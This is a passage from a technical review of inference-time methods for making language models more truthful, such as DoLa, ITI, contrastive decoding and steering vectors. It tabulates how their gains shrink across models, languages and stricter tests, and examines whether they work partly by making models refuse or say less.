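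This resembles VCD's failure, since the difference between the two predictions looks much the same for true and false answers. But it concerns one method and only the most confident errors. Context-aware decoding may behave differently because its amateur isn't given the document, so the document's contribution can't cancel out the way the picture's does in ICD. Whether that contribution corrects more answers than it spoils depends on the document and the question.

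## Do the gains carry over to other models, languages and questions?

DoLa and inference-time intervention (ITI) drew attention in 2023 with large gains on TruthfulQA. According to Sun, ITI raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. DoLa raised the score of LLaMA-7B itself by about 12 points, from around 25%. Researchers who later tried these methods on other models mostly found much smaller gains, and often none.

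### DoLa on ten models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, ran DoLa on ten models from seven families. They used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA and a second test, FACTOR, in which a model has to prefer the true continuation of a news passage to false ones. For each model they tried four ranges of candidate layers and then six thresholds for the plausibility constraint, and reported the setting that did best on the test itself, which favours DoLa. Each cell gives the score without DoLa and then with it, in percent:

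| Model | TruthfulQA: true answer ranked first | TruthfulQA: probability on true answers | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
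| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

With DoLa, only LLaMA and Pythia clearly improved on TruthfulQA, and Pythia lost three points on FACTOR. Five models barely changed and three got worse. The paper's appendix lists slightly different baselines for a few models, but the pattern is the same. Chuang and colleagues developed DoLa on the original LLaMA family, one of the two that clearly improved.

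Even the two gains depend on an unusual setting, because both models did best with the plausibility constraint switched off. At the original threshold of 0.1, LLaMA ranked a true answer first on 25.5% of questions with DoLa and 25.7% without it, while Pythia did so on 23.0% with DoLa and 22.5% without it. The probability on true answers still rose, but by less. Switching the constraint off does no harm on a multiple-choice test, but a model that generated text this way could choose tokens like "NetMessage".

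Part of DoLa's original multiple-choice gain came from how Chuang and colleagues scored the answers. A plain model's score for an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive, so extra words can't raise the total. DoLa's score for a token is a difference between two log-probabilities, which can be positive. Unless a softmax turns these scores back into probabilities, an answer can score higher just because it is longer. For example, ten tokens at +2 each total 20, while four tokens at +3 each total only 12. This can raise DoLa's accuracy on TruthfulQA, where the right answer to some questions is the longest one.

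Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the effect without using DoLa. They shifted LLaMA's ordinary logits so that the lowest was zero, added 20 to each and skipped the softmax. The share of questions with a true answer ranked first rose from 25.7% to 31.8%, the same as DoLa's best result. The same change raised OLMo's share from 25.1% to 34.4%. With correct scoring, DoLa's gain on LLaMA in the probability on true answers fell from 23 points to 11. This scoring mistake affects only multiple-choice scores, so it can't explain gains on answers that a model writes itself.

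The same paper tested two other methods, function vectors and task vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families. Both try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. After a few examples such as "France: Paris", a model will usually complete "Japan:" with "Tokyo", and the vector is supposed to produce the same answer without the examples. The paper measured how often each method reached 90% of the accuracy the model had with five examples in its prompt. Task vectors did so on only 35% of the combinations of model and task. Function vectors did so on 20% with their original settings and on 52% after a long search for better ones.

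These tasks, which include antonyms, capitals and translation, test whether a few attention heads hold most of the relevant information, an assumption behind both function vectors and ITI. They don't test truthfulness. In GPT-J, an older model, a vector built from 2 of the 448 heads came close to the best accuracy on capitals, but in a Mistral model the vector had no effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads.

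### Why the early layers make a poor amateur

DoLa assumes that a model's knowledge of a fact builds up gradually through its layers, so that an early layer acts as a weaker version of the whole model. Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions from layer to layer. In most models, both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same late layer, so an early layer's prediction does little to separate the right answer from the wrong one. In OLMo, whose developers publish versions from throughout its training, this pattern was already present after 100 billion tokens. Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' architectures but found no difference that explained which models DoLa helped.

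In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the early layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made predictions with an average entropy of 11.75 across 1,000 trivia questions, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For this model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is log 128,256, or 11.76, which occurs when every token is equally likely. The early layer's predictions were therefore almost uniform. On average, fewer than one of its top 25 tokens was among the full model's top 25.

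If the early layer's prediction is uniform, log q_early(x) is the same for every token, so subtracting it from log q_final(x) doesn't change how the tokens rank. Greedy decoding then picks the same token with DoLa as without it.

DoLa makes this more likely because it contrasts the final layer with the candidate layer that differs most from it, which tends to be the least developed. The choice is supposed to adapt to each token, but in practice DoLa consistently chose the lowest candidate, which was layer 16 when the 16 to 31 range was used and layer 0 when the 0 to 15 range was used.

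DoLa nevertheless changed this model's written answers to TruthfulQA. The share of truthful answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1%, while the share of informative ones rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. An almost uniform contrast is unlikely to have caused this, and the repetition penalty used with DoLa is a more plausible cause. The prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, so penalizing words already in the prompt would discourage that reply and lead to more answers, some of them false. Yu and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it's unclear whether their greedy baseline had the same penalty.

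### DoLa outside English

*Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested DoLa on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Average accuracy changed by −0.5 to +0.4 points for four of the five models, but fell from 10.3% to 5.8% for the fifth, DeepSeek-7B.

They blame a mismatch of languages between layers. When Mistral-7B solves a problem in Chinese, its layers favour English and predict hardly any Chinese tokens until the last few. Subtracting an earlier layer's mostly English prediction from a later Chinese one therefore raises the scores of Chinese tokens, whether or not they are correct.

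This can't be the whole explanation, because DoLa also lowered accuracy in English. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on the English problems fell from 17.2% to 11.2%, and Llama 3 8B lost an average of 3.3 points across three English reasoning tests.

Zhu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues proposed similar fixes. Instead of stopping early, their amateur skips some of the lower or middle layers and then runs the rest. Its predictions are in the right language and its mistakes are plausible, much like those of the small models in the original contrastive decoding. In Yu and colleagues' version, the amateur's predictions had an entropy of 2.27 and shared, on average, 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model. One of Zhu and colleagues' two versions skips a randomly placed block of layers. It raised average accuracy across the 11 languages on all five models, by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

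PruneCD, Yu and colleagues' method, uses a better amateur model, but it helped much less with facts than with mathematics. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on mathematics problems from 77.2% to 81.4%, but on two sets of factual questions accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 67.5% and from 37.0% to 37.6%.

On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the product of truth and informativeness rose from 37% to 79%. Much of this increase seems to depend on replies in which the model wrote "I have no comment" and then explained why it was unsure. The model often replied this way with PruneCD, and the judges scored these replies as both truthful and informative even though they didn't answer the question. The method also required a different strength for each kind of test. Yu and colleagues used 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA and 0.1 to 0.3 on the other question sets.

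### Stricter tests on instruction-tuned models

Most people now use models trained to follow instructions, which score much higher on TruthfulQA than LLaMA-7B did. In Sun's tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 61% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 76%. Sun asked whether the older gains survive on such models under six controls:

- training learned methods on questions from outside the test
- using more than one judge
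- comparing each method with simple changes to temperature and similar settings
- checking answers of matched length, and non-refusals, separately
- computing confidence intervals
- repeating runs with different random seeds

The learned adapter described in the first section appeared to gain 7.5 points when its training data included 27% of the TruthfulQA questions. After Sun trained it on 512 examples from another source, it lost 2.0 points, as reported in that section (95% confidence interval −4.9 to +1.1).

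The drop can't all be attributed to leaked test questions. In another experiment in the same paper, an adapter with the same 27% overlap scored 1.5 points below greedy decoding, and Sun doesn't reconcile the two results. The cleanly trained adapter's scores also varied between experiments, at +1.5, +1.0 and −2.0. The choice of judge mattered even more. On the same 100 questions, the adapter scored one point above greedy decoding with a Llama judge, three points below with the same judge and a different prompt, and 21 points below with a Qwen judge.

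The adapter's changes to the text give a better reason to doubt it. It changed 15.3% of the tokens, spread evenly through the answers, and more than half of the changed tokens were function words such as "the" and "of". A method that corrected facts would mainly change the words that state them.

Sun tested DoLa, ITI and contrastive decoding much less thoroughly, reimplementing all three and running them on only 100 questions. Greedy decoding scored 59%, DoLa 58%, contrastive decoding 57% and ITI 56%. The table for all 817 questions includes only one token-level method, the adapter. If a method changes the verdict on a fifth of the questions, as the adapter did, the 95% interval for its difference from greedy decoding on 100 questions is about nine points either way. These results are therefore consistent with a modest gain or loss, but hard to reconcile with gains of 12 or 30 points.

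The ITI result is even weaker. Sun tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, whereas Li and colleagues, who introduced the method, chose 15. If both used the same units, Sun never tested the strength that produced the original gain.

The full benchmark has limits too. Sun estimates that it can reliably detect only effects of 4.8 points or more. (The paper's limitations section ties this figure to 200 questions, but the confidence intervals fit the full set better.)

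Sun argues that the gains are smaller because instruction training has already fixed most of the errors that adjusting the output can fix. That may be true of ITI, but it doesn't explain DoLa's failures. In Da Silva and colleagues' tests, OLMo started about as low as LLaMA, ranking a true answer first on 25% of questions, and DoLa still didn't improve it.

### Asking the model to reason first

Sun got larger gains from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before it answers. This changes only the prompt, so it isn't a form of inference-time guidance, but it competes with guidance because it needs no retraining either. The table shows the change from greedy decoding, in points, on TruthfulQA and two other sets of factual questions:

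| Model and method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adapter | −2.0 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chain of thought | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adapter | +3.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chain of thought | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |

Longer answers don't explain the gain on TruthfulQA. When Sun told the Llama model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, it scored 75%, with answers less than half as long as those from greedy decoding. The reasoning apparently has to come before the answer, since asking for an explanation afterward lowered the score by 1.5 points.

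The 12-point gain from chain of thought needs checking on the full benchmark, because it appears to come from a sample of 200 questions. A self-critique prompt, which has the model criticise and revise its first answer, gained 12.5 points on that sample but only 3.1 on all 817 questions. Both figures amount to a net gain of 25 questions, so if the sample came from the same 817, the prompt produced no net gain on the other 617. The chain-of-thought gain might shrink in the same way, but it is unlikely to vanish, because chain of thought also helped on the other two question sets.

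### When a steering vector works

A steering vector that works on average may still fail on many individual questions. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering did nothing or pushed the model the wrong way on some inputs, and that some behaviours did not respond to it at all, according to Braun (2025) in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The vectors also generalised poorly to prompts that differed from the ones used to build them.

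To find out why, Braun used Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. One set tests impatience, with questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each of 250 questions, Braun recorded the activations at one layer after the impatient answer and after the patient one, and subtracted the second from the first. The steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun then tested it on 500 new questions by measuring how much it changed the logit of the impatient answer relative to the patient one. A negative change means steering shifted the model toward the patient answer, the opposite of the intended effect.

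Two properties of the recorded activations predicted how well steering worked. One is how closely the individual differences align. Braun measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers. If two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it, so the average describes both questions well. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so adding this vector misses most of what separates the two answers to either question. If a question's difference pointed against the average, adding the average would probably push the model in the wrong direction. Across the 36 sets, those with higher similarity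 had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

Sets were also easier to steer when the two kinds of answer were better separated along the steering direction. To measure separation, Braun projected the activations onto that direction and divided the distance between the two averages by the typical spread around them. If the averages are 2 apart and the spread is 0.5, the result is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the spread is 2, the result is 1, and a random impatient answer lies further along the direction than a random patient one only 76% of the time, assuming both groups follow bell curves.

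A developer could compute both numbers before generating any steered text and drop the vectors that are likely to fail. Collecting more examples probably won't improve those vectors much, since for most sets, a vector built from 100 examples had a similarity above 0.9 with one built from 500. Changing the training prompts didn't help much either. Braun tried seven prompt formats, and the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others.

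Braun concludes that steering fails when no single direction captures the behaviour. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that one direction doesn't contain everything an attention head encodes about truth. But Braun's evidence is a set of correlations from one 7B model released in 2023, and the questions concern an assistant's attitudes and personality and have single-token answers. So the same two numbers may not predict whether a truthfulness vector will improve a written answer.

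### Steering that did carry over

Some steering methods work across models and datasets. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) presents LinEAS, a method for making models less toxic. LinEAS multiplies each activation it targets by one number and adds another. It fits these numbers for all layers together, because a change in one layer alters what the next one receives. The fitting aims to make the activations for 32 toxic sentences follow the same distribution as those for 32 non-toxic ones.

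The 64 sentences came from one dataset and the test prompts from two others. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs on the harder of the two test datasets, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. "Constant vectors" means contrastive activation addition at every layer.

| | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs, no steering | 23.1 | 13.4 | 18.6 | 25.2 |
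| Toxic outputs, ITI | 18.2 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 20.7 |
| Toxic outputs, LinEAS | 12.7 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| Toxic outputs, constant vectors | 5.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| MMLU, no steering | 61.0 | 53.0 | 48.3 | 74.3 |
| MMLU, LinEAS | 60.0 | 52.2 | 48.1 | 73.6 |
| MMLU, constant vectors | 37.7 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 48.6 |

LinEAS cut toxicity by 35% to 70% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most one point. ITI also reduced toxicity on all four models, though by less. Constant vectors gave the lowest toxicity but badly damaged the models. DeepSeek-7B scored 23.1% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four options. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that a model producing random sentences would also have low toxicity.

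The method carried over here, but new numbers had to be fitted for each model. The place of the intervention also mattered. Applying ITI to a different part of each layer, at twice the strength, raised DeepSeek-7B's toxicity from 18.6% to 28.1%. Truth may be harder to steer than toxicity, because toxic text can often be recognized by its vocabulary, while a false sentence can use almost the same words as a true one.

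Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models of about 70 billion parameters or fewer, which are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. Developers of closed models rarely give outsiders the activations and full logits that these methods need. The gains also don't change consistently with model size. In Da Silva and colleagues' tests, DoLa had no effect or did harm on the three largest models, but task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. In Sun's experiments, self-critique gained 13 points on a 70B model and 3 on an 8B model.

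## Does the model become more truthful, or does it say less?

Some inference-time steering methods lower a model's share of false claims partly by making it say less. The model may refuse more questions, answer more vaguely or name fewer of the objects in a picture. How much of the measured gain this explains varies by method, and the same method can behave differently on different models.

### Why "I have no comment" counts as true

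On TruthfulQA, a refusal counts as true even if the model could have answered correctly. Lin and colleagues chose this rule because nobody could systematically tell whether a model "knows" an answer it fails to give. They compare truth and informativeness to precision and recall. A model that answers only the easiest questions has high precision and low recall, because its answers are right but it leaves most questions unanswered.

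The instructions to human raters in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) show that the same answer can be rated differently for truthfulness and informativeness. If the question is what happens if you smash a mirror, "7 years of bad luck" is informative but false, while "I am not sure" is true but uninformative. An off-topic answer is also uninformative, though it can still be true.

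The truth score can change without guidance. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 different prompts, its truth score changed considerably, but the share of answers that were both true and informative did not.

### What steering did to LLaMA's answers

Refusals explain little of ITI's original gain. In one full run on LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues raised the share of true answers from 31.6% to 54.5%, while the share of informative answers fell only from 96.7% to 93.3%. Even if every uninformative answer was true, 47.8% of the steered answers were both true and informative, compared with at most 31.6% without steering.

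Informativeness fell more on Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA. Its truth score rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, and the product of truth and informativeness rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the product by the truth score implies that informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%.

The answers, which Li and colleagues print in an appendix, are less impressive than the scores. Three categories of TruthfulQA consist of trick questions about people, places and other things with confusing names. Steering changed 13 of the 46 answers in these categories from false to true, but none of the 13 gives the right answer. One question describes a software entrepreneur called Elon and asks for his last name, which is Gasper. The unsteered model said "Elon Musk". The steered model described Musk as a South African-born business magnate, which counted as true because it is true of Musk. Another answer changed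 from "Jennifer Lopez" to "Jennifer", and three became refusals. These are shifted errors, and the informativeness score probably missed many of them, since it rated 93.3% of all answers as informative.

Other changes were real corrections. Steering changed the model's answer from the claim that cold weather shows global warming is not happening to the claim that cold weather shows nothing about global warming. It also replaced one refusal with a proper answer, that rainbows have no taste. But on the question of what Salieri did to Mozart, steering replaced the false answer that Salieri killed him with another false answer, that the two were not contemporaries. The automatic judge marked the new answer true.

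Li and colleagues tracked the truth score and the number of "I have no comment" replies as they raised the steering strength, and found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. They advise users who are very worried about falsehoods to turn the strength up, and others to use a more moderate setting.

Choosing a method by its truth score alone can be misleading, as one variant of ITI shows. The variant steers individual activations picked from across the network instead of whole attention heads. It scored 55.3% for truth, against 45.1% for standard ITI, but only 39.2% on the product of truth and informativeness, against 42.3%. The implied informativeness is 71% for the variant and 94% for the standard version.

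Strong steering probably produces refusals because ITI computes its direction from TruthfulQA's reference answers, and some of the true answers are "I have no comment". Steering can certainly cause refusals. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions to three families of models generally made them refuse more prompts that they would otherwise have answered. The effect was largest in Llama and smallest in Gemma.

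### Turning up the contrast

As Sun raised the weight of contrastive decoding from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and the share that were both fell from 66% to 40%. The table shows the percentage of answers with each of the four possible outcomes, calculated by subtraction from these figures. Its columns for greedy decoding and a weight of 0.5 come from Sun's main comparison on 100 questions.

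| | Greedy | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 59 | 66 | 57 | 40 |
| True but uninformative | 7 | 18 | 36 | 53 |
| False but informative | 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| False and uninformative | 24 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

At the strongest setting, the model gave 26 fewer useful answers per hundred than at the weakest, and made nine fewer false statements. Sun concludes that the method makes the model more cautious but not more accurate, which seems right for this range of weights.

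The comparison with greedy decoding is harder to interpret. At a weight of 0.5, the share of true answers is 27 points higher, but the share of informative false answers, the kind most likely to mislead, is only six points lower. The rest of the gain comes from the near disappearance of answers that are, oddly, both false and uninformative.

The weakest setting's 66% is even odder. It is seven points above greedy decoding and five above the best simple temperature setting, yet Sun writes that no earlier method beats simple temperature tuning and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Seven points could be chance on 100 questions, but truth also rises from 66% to 84%, even though a weight of 0.1 should barely change the logits.

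The sweep may have used a different judge or different questions from the main comparison. Sun found that rewording the judge's instructions alone raised the score of the same greedy answers from 59% to 83%. Running the sweep at a weight of zero would show whether the jump comes from the contrast or from the setup. Until then, the fall from 66% to 40% is better evidence than any comparison between the sweep and greedy decoding.

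### Refusals in chat models

In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Wang who wrote the decoding survey) counted refusals directly. Their method, also called IDEEA, picks a steering direction to suit each input instead of using one for all. They compared it with ITI, contrastive activation addition ("constant vector" in the table) and spectral editing, which applies a fixed projection to the activations. The table gives their TruthfulQA results for Llama-2-7B, in percent. The last column is the share of uninformative answers minus the share of refusals.

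| | True | Informative | Both | Refusals | Other uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.7 | 63.0 | 56.7 | 36.5 | 0.5 |
| ITI | 95.7 | 54.9 | 50.9 | 30.6 | 14.5 |
| Constant vector | 92.4 | 83.0 | 75.7 | 15.4 | 1.6 |
| Spectral editing | 98.2 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| IDEEA | 92.9 | 84.8 | 78.5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

Wang and colleagues write that ITI's refusal rate "climbs" to 31% and that IDEEA cuts it to 8%. The claim about IDEEA is right, but the unsteered model refused 36.5% of the questions, so ITI lowered the refusal rate. ITI also raised the share of answers that were uninformative without being refusals, from almost nothing to 14.5%. A test that counted only phrases like "I have no comment" would therefore have shown an improvement even though the answers became less useful.

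In the table, the constant vector more than halved Llama-2-7B's refusals, and spectral editing, which also treats every input alike, produced the fewest. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that a single direction pushes a chat model toward whichever kind of truthful answer it produces most readily, often a refusal.

In tests on six models, ITI always raised the truth score, but its effect on informativeness varied. Informativeness fell on both Llama models and on Mistral, hardly changed on Qwen, and rose from 73.2% to 90.9% on the larger Gemma model. All these runs used settings chosen for the best joint score, so they show little about what happens at higher strengths.

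### Answering fewer prompts

TruthfulQA answers are short. FActScore tests long answers by asking for biographies, splitting each into single claims and measuring the share that a reference source supports. Refusals contain no claims and don't count toward the score, so careful researchers also report the share of prompts the model answered.

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, did this for several methods on the chat versions of Llama 2. "Induced contrast" in the table is a contrastive method whose amateur is a model deliberately made to hallucinate. The last two columns, calculated by multiplying the others, estimate how many supported and unsupported claims the model makes per prompt, counting a refusal as zero.

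| | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Claims supported | Supported per prompt | Unsupported per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, unmodified | 77.0% | 37.6 | 52.5% | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| 13B, DoLa | 55.8% | 46.7 | 59.8% | 15.6 | 10.5 |
| 13B, induced contrast | 46.9% | 43.4 | 59.5% | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| 13B, ITI | 78.9% | 34.5 | 55.3% | 15.1 | 12.2 |
| 7B, unmodified | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8% | 10.9 | 6.2 |
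| 7B, DoLa | 40.7% | 48.7 | 61.3% | 12.2 | 7.7 |

With DoLa, the 13B model's score rose by 7.3 points, but it answered 21 fewer prompts per hundred. The score could have risen without any answer improving, if DoLa only made the model refuse some prompts it had previously answered and left its other answers unchanged. If the unmodified model averaged about 33% on the refused prompts, its average on the rest would be 59.8%, exactly the score observed with DoLa. That average is plausible for prompts about people the model has little information about. Comparing the two versions only on prompts that both answered would test this, but Bi and colleagues don't report that comparison.

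Still, DoLa did not make the 13B model say less overall. Its answers were longer, so it produced about as many supported claims as before and roughly a quarter fewer unsupported ones. Users asking about well-known people may have been better off, but more of those asking about lesser-known people got no answer. Induced contrast is a clearer case of saying less, because it cut supported claims by a fifth.

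The pattern doesn't hold for every model and method. On the 7B model, DoLa slightly raised the response rate and lowered the score. With ITI, the 13B model scored 2.8 points higher and answered slightly more prompts, though it made fewer claims in each answer. Response rate may well also explain why the unmodified 7B model outscores the unmodified 13B model by 11 points, since it answers only half as many prompts.

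### Captions that leave things out

Researchers can also count what a model leaves out of its captions. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six inference-time methods on three models. Methods that produced fewer captions with invented objects also tended to name fewer real objects, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two rates. The researchers call this "risk suppression".

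Two of the six methods reduced hallucinations without lowering recall. The two contrastive methods made captions more detailed but less accurate.

Whether a loss of recall cancels out a gain in accuracy depends on how accurate the model would have been if it had just stopped sooner. Invented objects tend to come late in a caption, so cutting captions short removes more false objects than true ones. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026, not the Lee who tested context-aware decoding) used early stopping as a baseline. Lee made LLaVA-1.5-7B stop earlier by adding a constant to the logit of the end-of-caption token, and adjusted the constant until recall matched that of the model under test.

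The models Lee tested had extra training to reduce hallucination and weren't using guidance, but the baseline applies to guidance too. The table compares it with results from *FADE* (2026) for VCD and two other inference-time methods: PAI, which strengthens the model's attention to the picture, and VISTA, a form of activation steering. The early-stopping rates are estimates from Lee's matched comparisons.

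| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object mentions that are invented | Real objects named |
|---|---|---|
| *FADE*: no guidance | 14.8% | 80.6% |
| *FADE*: VCD | 16.5% | 82.1% |
| *FADE*: PAI | 9.8% | 74.8% |
| *FADE*: VISTA | 6.5% | 62.6% |
| Lee: no guidance | 14.4% | 80.5% |
| Lee: stopping early | 10.6% | 76.2% |
| Lee: stopping earlier | 7.6% | 68.4% |
| Lee: stopping earlier still | 6.3% | 65.1% |

VISTA cut the share of captions with an invented object from 49.8% to 19.2%, but stopping early gave about the same rate of invented mentions and kept slightly more of the real objects. PAI's results are also close to those from stopping early. The two papers used separate samples of images, so small differences mean little, but their results without steering are nearly identical.

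Early stopping reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement in three of the trained models, so it doesn't explain all of it. The best of them, RLAIF-V, still had about four points fewer invented mentions than the early-stopping baseline at the same recall, which is a real gain in accuracy.

Most of the problem does not show up in caption length. The original model wrote 90 words per caption and named 3.2 kinds of object, while the trained models wrote 75 to 93 words but named only 2.1 to 2.8 kinds. When Lee matched captions by length instead of recall, early stopping reproduced at most 22% of the improvement in the three trained models.

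Some methods do shorten captions, but only one part of the method may be responsible. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) combines a trained adapter with an inference-time penalty on naming objects when certain attention heads give little weight to the picture. Together these cut the share of captions with an invented object from 37% to 23%, but recall fell from 78% to 70% and captions shrank from 61 words to 30. The penalty alone cut the share only to 31% and left the length unchanged. The adapter therefore caused the shortening, probably because its training examples were short captions written by people.

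Saying less doesn't guarantee fewer errors. In *BTS* (2026), contrasting the model with a version that saw no image shortened captions by 16% and raised the share of mentioned objects that were invented. Applying the contrast only at selected points restored most of the length and raised recall slightly above that of greedy decoding, but the extra invented objects remained.

### When a refusal is a gain

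If a model can't reach the right answer, "I don't know" is the best response it can give, because people who hear a confident falsehood have no reason to look elsewhere. A steering method that produces such a refusal has improved the output. To distinguish these refusals from refusals that replace correct answers, a tester has to know how the model would have answered without steering.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a way to test whether steering makes a model more truthful or makes it say less. The model gives one greedy answer and five sampled answers to each factual question, and it may answer "I don't know". The paper calls a wrong greedy answer a "knowledge-available error" if at least one of the sampled answers is right. The experiment then steers the model toward "unknown" and counts how many abstentions replace correct answers and how many replace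 errors.

Sorting refusals this way gives four cases:

- If the question has no answer, such as which razor is objectively the best, a refusal is correct.
- If the model was wrong and no sample was right, a refusal is a gain.
- If the model was wrong but the right answer was within reach, a refusal is safer than the falsehood but still a failure. A test that scores only truth counts it as a full success, so it is a shifted error.
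- If the model was right, a refusal is a plain loss.

Neither of the usual scores distinguishes these cases. Suppose one method turns 20 wrong answers into refusals, and another does the same but also refuses 20 questions the model had answered correctly. Both gain 20 points for truth. On the joint score, the second method loses 20 points, as it should, but the first gains nothing, even if the model could not have answered those questions correctly.

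It is hard to measure how often a model refuses a question it could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took true-or-false questions that models had answered with "unknown" because of the prompt, removed that option and asked again. A model that guesses is right half the time, so if the forced answers are right with probability P, the model knew an estimated 2P − 1 of them. The pooled estimate across several models and datasets was about 32%, with a range from 5% to 67%. These refusals came from prompts, not steering. The formula also assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, which is false for popular misconceptions, where the model leans toward the wrong answer.

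Whether a more cautious model is better also depends on how much harm a mistake does. In Sun's sweep, the strongest setting produced 26 fewer useful answers and nine fewer false ones. That is worthwhile only if a false answer does about three times as much harm as a useful one does good, which could easily be true for questions about drug doses but is unlikely for most trivia.

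## Does repairing one kind of faithfulness damage another?

TruthfulQA questions come without a document, so a higher score doesn't show how the model will use text in its prompt. Many applications depend on such text. For example, a company's support assistant looks up the current refund policy and adds it to the prompt because the model's memory of the policy is missing or out of date. An intervention that made the model rely more on its memory could raise its TruthfulQA score and still worsen its answers to customers' refund questions.

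Two studies tested for this damage. One pushed models toward factuality and checked whether they still accepted new facts from the prompt, while the other pushed models toward the text in the prompt and checked whether they could still answer correctly from memory.

### Accepting a new fact

Bi and colleagues, who measured how often steered models declined to write a biography, also tested the same Llama 2 chat models on MQuAKE, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. The prompt contains invented facts, called edits, and the model has to reason from them. One question is about the spouse of the person who created *WWE Velocity*, a wrestling show, and asks for the official language of the spouse's country of citizenship. In reality, the creator is Vince McMahon, his wife is American and the answer is English. According to the edits, Stan Lee created the show and the official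 language of the US is German. Stan Lee's wife was also a US citizen, so the test counts "German" as correct.

The prompt gives three, five or ten worked examples before the question. In each example the answer follows from an edit, so it is clear what the user wants. The table shows results for the 7B model, in percent. TruthX is a steering method that uses a small trained network to find and edit the part of the activations related to truth. DoLa, induced contrast and ITI are the methods from the biography test.

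| Llama-2-7B-chat | TruthfulQA: probability on true answers | MQuAKE, 3 examples | MQuAKE, 10 examples | 10 examples, with reasoning | MQuAKE, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 54.6 | 68.5 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 54.5 |
| DoLa | 60.8 | 52.3 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 39.4 |
| Induced contrast | 69.1 | 50.1 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 29.8 |
| ITI | 54.7 | 51.9 | 67.5 | 65.7 | 31.5 |
| TruthX | 73.9 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 26.5 | 22.6 |

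With three examples, accuracy fell by 16.2 percentage points with DoLa, 16.6 with ITI, 18.4 with induced contrast and 41.8 with TruthX. (These are differences between accuracies. The paper gives some changes as percentages of the baseline, such as TruthX's loss of 61.1%, and others in percentage points, such as DoLa's loss of 15.0 with five examples.) The 13B model started at 78.3% and lost between 14 and 23 points, depending on the method.

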